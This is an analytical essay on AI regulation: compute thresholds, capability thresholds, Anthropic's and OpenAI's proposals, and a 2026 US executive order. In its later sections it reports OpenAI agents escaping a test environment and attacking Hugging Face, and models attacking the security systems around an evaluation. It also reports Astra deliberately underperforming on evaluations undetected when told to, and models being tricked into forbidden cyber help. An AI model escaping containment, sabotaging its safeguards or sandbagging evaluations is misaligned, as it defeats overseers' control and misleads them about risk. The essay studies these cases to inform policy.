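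Reasoning models also weaken a common method outsiders use to estimate training compute. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for o1 or o3 because their scores also depend on inference compute. It still lists both as probably above 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that OpenAI had ample chips and likely built them on a model at least as good as GPT-4o.

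Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop. Research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose as the basis for a threshold, would not have shown a decline.

Epoch expected the reversal to be brief and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that developers were multiplying post-training compute by ten every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training matches it in eight months, and further growth then takes as much compute as growing the whole run. This is a good reason for a law to count post-training, as the EU and California do, because a count of pre-training alone would miss half the compute in such a run.

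### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Some rules would leave out later training if there is only a little of it. Pistillo and Villalobos want to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because adding each small adjustment would burden regulators for no benefit. They derive the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law. Random variation in a model's loss is about 1 percent, so they look for an improvement of 2 percent, and with loss proportional to C^−0.15 that takes

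0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent.

The calculation assumes that an operation spent on fine-tuning has about the same effect as one spent on pre-training. R1 is a counterexample. Its reasoning training cost less than 6 percent as much as V3's pre-training and would not have counted. The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model has the same weakness, since another company could have turned V3 into R1 without becoming R1's provider.

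Counting all later training would make the total complete, but it would hardly change R1's rank. A few percent more operations produced a large change in ability, so the problem here is using training compute as the measure.

### Distillation and synthetic data

A distilled model, or "student", gets much of its ability from a larger "teacher", but the student's compute total usually leaves out the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces training compute by up to a factor of ten. Much of their evidence is about model size, which is a loose guide to training compute. TinyBERT, for example, has 7.5 times fewer parameters than its teacher. In the one comparison they plot directly against compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

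They propose either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option would cover a company that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. But it would also cover weak students of strong teachers, which small teams can build. Six people built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

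Better counting can therefore close part of this gap. A company knows how much compute it used to train its own teacher model and could report it. It may not know how much another company's teacher used, and outsiders often can't tell whether there was a teacher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers are so specific. Even with full records, the law would need a rule for how much of the teacher's compute to assign to the student, because the number of operations doesn't determine that share.

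The compute used to make synthetic data is easier to count when the developer generates the data itself, because running a model takes a known number of operations per token. But the count may not show how much the data affects the model. Suppose each of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples took four attempts of 5,000 tokens. Generating them would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of V3's pre-training compute, although this data shaped much of how R1 writes and reasons.

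The total would matter more if developers repeated the process many times. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Two copies of the program played 25,000 games, running the model thousands of times per game to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's choices directly, and the improved model played the next round. A language-model developer that did something similar could use as much compute to generate data as for pre-training. A rule that counts private synthetic data, as the EU's does, would include that compute, while a count of pre-training alone could leave it out entirely.

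### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can also copy a trained model's parameters into part of a larger network and train the result. The larger model learns faster because some of its parameters are already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch.

That range comes mostly from small models such as BERT and GPT-2, which have a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The 76 percent figure is for an image classifier, and the best result for a language model under the same method was 60 percent. Savings at the frontier could be quite different. If the range held there, training a model equivalent to one from a 10^26 FLOP run would take between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

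A cumulative count fixes the simplest omission by including the starting model's training, but it still reflects the compute saved by enlarging a smaller model. In one comparison, the small model took 1 percent of the total compute and the enlarged one reached the same performance with about half the usual amount, so the cumulative total was still about half. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. That treats enlargement differently from other efficient methods, such as V3's division into experts, which can save just as much. Revising the threshold for everyone as methods improve would be more consistent.

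### Tools added after training

Developers and users also connect models to search engines, programming tools and stores of notes, with software called scaffolding that lets the model plan a task and act on the results of each step. *Beyond Training* argues that a modest model can become a powerful agent this way, and that the agent's ability comes as much from the scaffolding as from the model.

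Scaffolding doesn't need to change a model's parameters, so there may be no training operations to count, and a better counting rule wouldn't help. It can also be added long after a regulator has classified the model, by a company that has never trained one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says governments should be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value, and scaffolding is a strong reason to allow this. To learn what a scaffolded system can do, someone has to test the model with its tools attached, and test it again when the tools change.

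## Claude models below 10^26 and the 2026 dispute over where to draw the line

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by his account most of the year's Claude models do not legally count as frontier models. Anthropic wants governments to use a threshold of 10^25 instead.

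McCandlish leads much of Anthropic's safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, repeated the disclosure on 4 December and said many of the models had used far less than 10^26, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Both men were first authors on the 2020 scaling-law paper that helped make training compute look like a good guide to ability.

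### What the disclosure leaves out

McCandlish gave no total for any particular model and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. Anthropic's recent models run from Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2, and because he said only "most," his statement would be true even if the largest had taken 10^27 FLOP.

The counting method could move a model across the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone is below 10^26, but SB 53 counts the total, 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it. Anthropic's figures might also leave out the training of larger models that the released ones learned from, as the EU's count does.

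For now, Anthropic is the only source for the figure. For a report that came out on 5 November, it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. An outside evaluator with that kind of access could also verify compute totals. But ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that Anthropic "redacted a lot" of METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons would also apply to training compute totals.

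### Outside estimates

Willison (2025) reported on his software blog that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. If the cost was $30 million, that would have bought about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the price Heim and Koessler used, or about 1.8 × 10^25 at the price DeepSeek reported for V3. Both figures lie between the European and American thresholds.

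The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have passed 10^26 operations 7 to 15 months later, by the middle of 2026 at the latest. Most Claude models apparently stayed below that threshold. Perhaps "much bigger" described only Anthropic's top models, or the company found that better methods improved its models more than extra compute did.

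Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's models make the claim believable but don't confirm it. If its rough figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, and GPT-5 used less training compute, OpenAI had a leading model below 10^26 in 2025. But the training compute of reasoning models is hard to estimate from outside the company, so there is little evidence to check Anthropic's statement against.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associates leading frontier models with a much higher figure than Anthropic's, roughly 10^27 FLOP, but gives no source. Both figures could be right if the higher one describes only the very largest models. A legislator who took 10^27 as typical would think that a threshold of 10^26 had plenty of margin.

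Kumar and Manning forecast that 24 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, within a range of 12 to 38. The disclosure that most of one leading developer's releases are below the line makes the lower part of that range look slightly more likely, though other companies may be training larger models.

### OpenAI's alternative: pre-training loss

Kaplan made his statement while arguing about a different measure, pre-training loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before any post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies compare their models by this loss and agree on common limits. He published OpenAI's figures as a start.

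Loss has one clear advantage over compute: it falls when a company finds a way to train a better model with the same number of operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but he points out that different companies' loss figures are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training.

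Kaplan's figures show how much that can be. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but 3.5 scored 130 and 3.7 scored 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

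He also gave figures that complicate any ranking by size. Anthropic uses automated tests to rate its models for misaligned behaviour, with lower ratings being better, and the rating falls as the pre-trained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that bigger models are also better at noticing that they are in a test, so the lower ratings may partly reflect that. The ratings also don't measure what a model could do for someone who misused it, which is the risk compute thresholds are mostly aimed at.

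Much of Kaplan's case against loss also applies to compute, since the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 barely raised the model's total training compute. Anthropic can still defend a compute threshold because it would use one to decide which companies must test and report, a more modest purpose than the limit Pachocki wanted on how far companies may go.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) set out its own rule in June, in a policy document called *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The rule would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

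- it develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The duties are considerably heavier than SB 53's. A covered developer would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish a summary of the results. It would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing, and the evaluator would see unredacted reports and publish a review. Anthropic also lists ways for an agency to fine a company or block its releases, but leaves that choice to legislators.

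Once a developer is covered, each model's exact training compute matters less. Its risk report, due every six months, would have to include all the models it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, so it could not leave out a capable model by keeping training compute below 10^25. This approach resembles the mixed trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered.

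If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only one to two years of that decline. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, recommends reviewing the threshold at least yearly, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. The lower threshold would already not cover DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

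### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress already has a higher compute threshold. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own.

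The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan's office summarised earlier in the year starts at 10^26 operations and has a top level for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. Anthropic's size test is much lower, and either revenue or spending is enough to meet it, so a company with large investors and no customers could qualify. But Anthropic uses company size to decide whether a developer is covered at all, while the FRONTIER Act uses it to decide which covered developers get the heaviest duties.

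The table shows how these rules and SB 53 apply to three invented developers, including the start-up and the retailer from the discussion of SB 53. I assume that neither of these two spends $1 billion a year on AI research, and that the retailer earns little from AI.

| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act, as first summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $80 million revenue | Basic duties | Exempt | Lower level |
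| Retailer: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 billion revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI company: 8 × 10^25 FLOP, $3 billion revenue from AI | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

McCandlish's disclosure makes it important that an AI company could sell some of the best models in the world and have no duties under California's law, because none of them was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Different thresholds could also apply at the same time. Anthropic opposes any federal law that displaces state rules unless the law is at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's framework. If Congress sets only a minimum, a state could adopt 10^25 while the federal line stayed at 10^26, and developers would have to track both.

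### David Sacks's objection

On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 threshold. He said it would impose costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller companies and independent developers could. EconoTimes doesn't mention the company-size condition in its account of his remarks.

That condition answers most of the objection. Very few independent developers would have $500 million in AI revenue, and the start-up in the table would have fewer duties under Anthropic's proposal than it has under SB 53. It would also be better off than under the EU AI Act, which has no size condition. Sacks would have a strong case against a 10^25 threshold on its own, since a run of that size costs about $7 million at 2024 prices.

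Some of his argument still applies to medium-sized companies. If the duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million from AI, but 0.1 percent for one earning $10 billion. A company approaching the line might delay a product to avoid crossing it. The spending condition could also cover a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, though it is hard to call such a company small.

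Anthropic's proposed scope also has ordinary drafting problems that would affect which smaller firms have to hire lawyers. It counts "AI-derived" revenue, and a search engine or online shop that uses AI throughout its business could dispute how much of its income that includes. Unlike SB 53, it has no rule for adding up the revenue of affiliated companies.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in December. Its shares had begun trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, at a valuation that Hashim and colleagues put at $1.3 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options. A company in that position could gain a lot from rules that are expensive for its rivals. A claim to have built leading models with relatively little compute is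 also good publicity.

McCandlish says the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most companies. This is plausible, because if most Claude models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, the change would bring much of the company's range under the law. But rivals publish too little about their training for anyone to make the comparison, and GPT-5 was probably in the same band. Anthropic also already publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks and which its own proposal would require. The change might therefore add less work for Anthropic than for a competitor that publishes less.

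*Same Song, New Ticker*, by the independent writer of Tech Trenches, is more suspicious. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The article objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the work begin, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay happened. It adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, though it acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Outsiders lack evidence for the compute figures too. Outside evaluators could provide it, and Anthropic's proposal would require such evaluators.

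According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, which is a much greater burden than writing reports. If Congress borrowed the states' definition of a frontier model, the wait would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also argued for a lower threshold by citing a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. McCandlish wrote that, according to a California state report, the breach fell outside the law because of the 10^26 threshold.

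California's Government Operations Agency prepared the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November. Governor Newsom presented it two days later, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Its recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them.

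There is another explanation for why SB 53 didn't cover the breach, and it has nothing to do with compute. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage would usually not qualify, even if the model had taken 10^28 operations to train. (SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, so the details of what the agents did could matter.)

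The state's proposed remedies fit this second explanation. Random Lengths News reported in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) that Newsom, in his order of 18 September, asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says the November report would make companies disclose any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. Neither his summary nor CalMatters's mentions the 10^26 line, so they do not support McCandlish's claim about the report.

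Both explanations could still be right. A reportable incident must involve a frontier model and be of a kind the law lists. If the OpenAI models took less than 10^26 operations to train, the breach met neither condition, and California would have to change both definitions to cover a similar breach. If they took more, only the list of incidents excluded it. The models' training compute would settle the question, and OpenAI is best placed to know it.

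Anthropic's proposal might not have covered the breach either. It would lower the compute threshold, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. A developer well above 10^25 could therefore have no duty to report an escape that did only digital damage. California's November report goes further on this point than Anthropic did in June.

### Counting compute for a different purpose

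According to Wiblin, most of California's recommendations would apply to large frontier AI companies. These companies would have to meet state safety standards, admit licensed evaluators and prove that they can shut their models down. Unless legislators change SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, a company that keeps every model below 10^26 would be exempt from the new rules too, whatever its revenue.

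The report also proposes a compute-based rule that doesn't depend on model size. Every quarter, companies would report how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would address recursive self-improvement more directly than a training threshold, because a company can use many modest models to speed up its research.

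A cap on the share of computation given to automated research can restrict a company that does less of it than an unrestricted competitor. Suppose one company performs 10^28 operations a year and gives 10 percent of them to automated research, while another performs 10^27 and gives it 40 percent. A cap of 25 percent would restrict only the second company, although the first does two and a half times as much automated research. Another difficulty, which Wiblin raises, is that the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by calling the work something else.

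## Ranking by tested capability: company frameworks and the 2026 US order

A model that reaches the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute falls outside the American state laws, but a good test of its capabilities would still identify it. Leading AI companies use capability thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs, and a US executive order of June 2026 uses one to choose which models the government wants to see before release.

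### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The first version's scale had low, medium, high and critical levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company dropped the lower two and now decides only whether a model has reached "high" or "critical".

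OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up new routes. A High model must have safeguards. A Critical model needs stronger ones, both during development and before release, but the rating does not ban it.

A scale like this ranks only the abilities someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI is still working out how to test several others, including whether a model can copy itself, undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly on a test. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object that company frameworks concentrate on the misuse of advanced abilities. They worry that this neglects harms such as large-scale discrimination, and small specialised tools that could do damage alongside a frontier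 model.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, then spent another 25 days testing before it settled the rating.

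OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write working attacks on known software flaws. Information about those flaws was already public, so Astra might have seen some of it in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than Sol did, while generating far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

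Security experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built a browser attack that started when someone opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

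The experts' results matter more to the rating than the perfect benchmark score, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and the Critical definition concerns unknown ones. But the definition requires success against "many" systems, and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough. Its decision looks suitably cautious, but another company could have seen the same results and rated Astra High. OpenAI's posts on the rating don't give Astra's training compute, and their reasoning doesn't depend on it.

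The published results also reflect a version for approved security work, which has fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. That is the right version to rate if the concern is a thief or insider getting around the safeguards. For ordinary customers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Because Astra still complied with some requests, OpenAI added monitoring and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

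Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. By then, the company had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

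### Anthropic's compute trigger for tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 also matched specific capabilities with specific safety measures, but it tied the timing of capability tests to compute. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute had risen fourfold, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

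The three-month schedule would usually have come before the compute trigger. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so it takes nearly seven months to rise fourfold. The compute trigger mattered more when a company trained a much larger model all at once.

Effective compute is easier to use this way than in a law, because a company that compares a new model with its own previous one doesn't have to agree on a conversion rate with its rivals, and a mistake only makes a test come early or late. Anthropic kept the fourfold figure when it revised the policy in October 2024, but applied it to performance in areas relevant to the risks. The federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 use raw compute and require a risk report every six months, instead of tying regular assessments to increases in effective compute.

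### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring advanced cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

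Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. The 2023 order also covered biological risks. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) quotes intelligence-office guidance that describes frontier models as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge on public benchmarks. Outsiders could apply that description much more easily, but the 2026 order doesn't use it.

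Officials finished the framework by the start of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and the process was "productive". Neither side has to publish the result of a review or even confirm that one took place, so the public can't check whether the government's assessment of Astra agrees with OpenAI's.

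The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* doubts that developers are free to decline, calling the framework voluntary "in name only". That view gained some support over the summer, when Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for 19 days under an export control order (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government used a different legal power for the shutdown, but a company deciding whether to cooperate would have noticed it.

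### Predictability, secrecy and appeal

The EU AI Act makes a useful comparison because it combines a published compute threshold with a way to challenge the result.

| | EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A company can estimate its total before training | A company has to ask the government about a model under development |
| Secrecy | Anyone can read the threshold and the guidelines on counting | The benchmarking process is classified |
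| Appeal | A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court |
| Capable models trained with little compute | Officials must find and designate them | The cyber tests can identify them if the developer takes part |

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. Publishing the capability threshold would help, but developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so only a measure like compute can give them that much notice. De Mooy accepts compute as a screen for this purpose. She proposes that officials publish a compute or capability screen and update it over time, but keep their detailed tests classified. She compares this with export controls on encryption, whose published rules stated the secret key length at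 which a product was covered.

If developers could see the test questions, their models might learn the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A company could also train a model to fail on exactly those questions. These are reasons to keep the questions secret, but not to hide which abilities officials test for, how strong the evidence must be or how many models they have reviewed.

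De Mooy argues that a developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. She wants the government to give written reasons and allow an appeal to a different authority, though appeals seem less important while companies can refuse to take part. She also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke another legal power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

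### Weaknesses of capability tests

Capability tests can reveal a model's risks only after it has been at least partly trained. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it had to pause internal work that did not meet the stricter rules, so some of that work had presumably been done under weaker protection. Anyone who stole the model in July would have had it before OpenAI knew how dangerous it was.

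Good tests also take money and time. For Astra, OpenAI needed new test problems and experts who could judge attacks on a browser and an operating system. Each successor needs its own tests, and an old model needs retesting when someone connects it to better tools. Testing can also cause harm. The July breach of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI agents were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym.

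A low score can understate what a model can do. An evaluator who allowed o1 only 50 submissions per problem in the programming olympiad would have placed it below the gold-medal level, but an attacker who allowed more submissions could have obtained gold-medal work.

Small tests add statistical uncertainty. Suppose a model fails all 20 problems on a test the size of OpenAI's new one. If it could really solve 14 percent of such problems, it would still fail all 20 about once in 20 tries, because

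0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

An evaluator could therefore reasonably read a score of zero as "probably below 14 percent", but not as "unable". A 14 percent success rate is enough for an attacker, who would succeed against about one target in seven. Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench doesn't show how much harder the problems could have been before it failed, so that test can't rank Astra against a stronger successor.

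A model may distort a test's result if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI gives no success rate, and the finding shows only that Astra can do this when asked, not that it does so unprompted. But it gives evaluators less reason to trust a reassuring score, particularly because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning.

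OpenAI also tested whether models would cheat on ExploitGym's hardest tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaved better in that setting. But a model that recognised the test would also have made no attempts, so the result can't show on its own how Astra would behave when it believed nobody was watching.

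Outside auditors can help with some of these weaknesses. Mondaq reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have also agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor can notice that a company tested with too few attempts or an old version of a model, but is no more able than the company to detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

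### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung assign different uses to three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is used to select models for closer attention, because a company knows a model's training compute early. A capability threshold is compared with test results to determine whether a company needs more safety measures before it trains or releases a model. A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and helps people set the capability threshold.

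Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a model can raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

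An invented example shows how such a limit could produce a capability threshold. Suppose 50 groups a year attempt a devastating cyberattack, and the government will accept at most 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of extra attacks is

groups × added chance of success × share of misuse that safeguards fail to stop.

Without safeguards, a model could add no more than 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success, because 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. If safeguards stopped 90 percent of misuse, the model could add 1 percentage point. Evaluators would then look for the test result that corresponds to that much help and use it as the capability threshold.

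The inputs are the weak point because nobody knows whether there are 50 groups or 500, and the larger number would make the limit ten times stricter. Koessler and colleagues think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for such decisions, and they warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions and rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI set its own definition of Critical, and its cyber definition covers what a model can do but not how much risk the public should accept.

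### Choosing which models to test

A compute threshold helps rank models by risk only if dangerous models usually exceed it. According to Anthropic, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, and even 10^25 would have missed DeepSeek's R1.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would bring in R1 and many less capable models. Small developers can afford a run of that size, but a full expert assessment like Astra's could take a large share of their budgets. Regulators could reduce the burden by first giving every general-purpose model above the threshold an inexpensive set of broad benchmarks, then testing for dangerous abilities only in those that scored close to the leading models. R1 would very likely have scored high enough to go on to the second stage. Companies have a commercial reason to do well on public benchmarks, so they would be less tempted to fail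 them deliberately than to fail a test for hacking.

Specialised biological models would still need their own rule. De Mooy gives other reasons to reassess a model, including major changes after training, the release of its weights and the number of people who use it.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in December OpenAI suggested setting shared capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which is closely related to pre-training loss. OpenAI would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations it wants to use alongside perplexity, because pre-training loss doesn't reflect post-training.

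A benchmark also can't replace the advance notice that compute provides. The developer of a smaller model learns only after training that the model needs closer testing. If the developer publishes the weights before anyone runs the tests, people can still learn about the risk from a bad result, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded.
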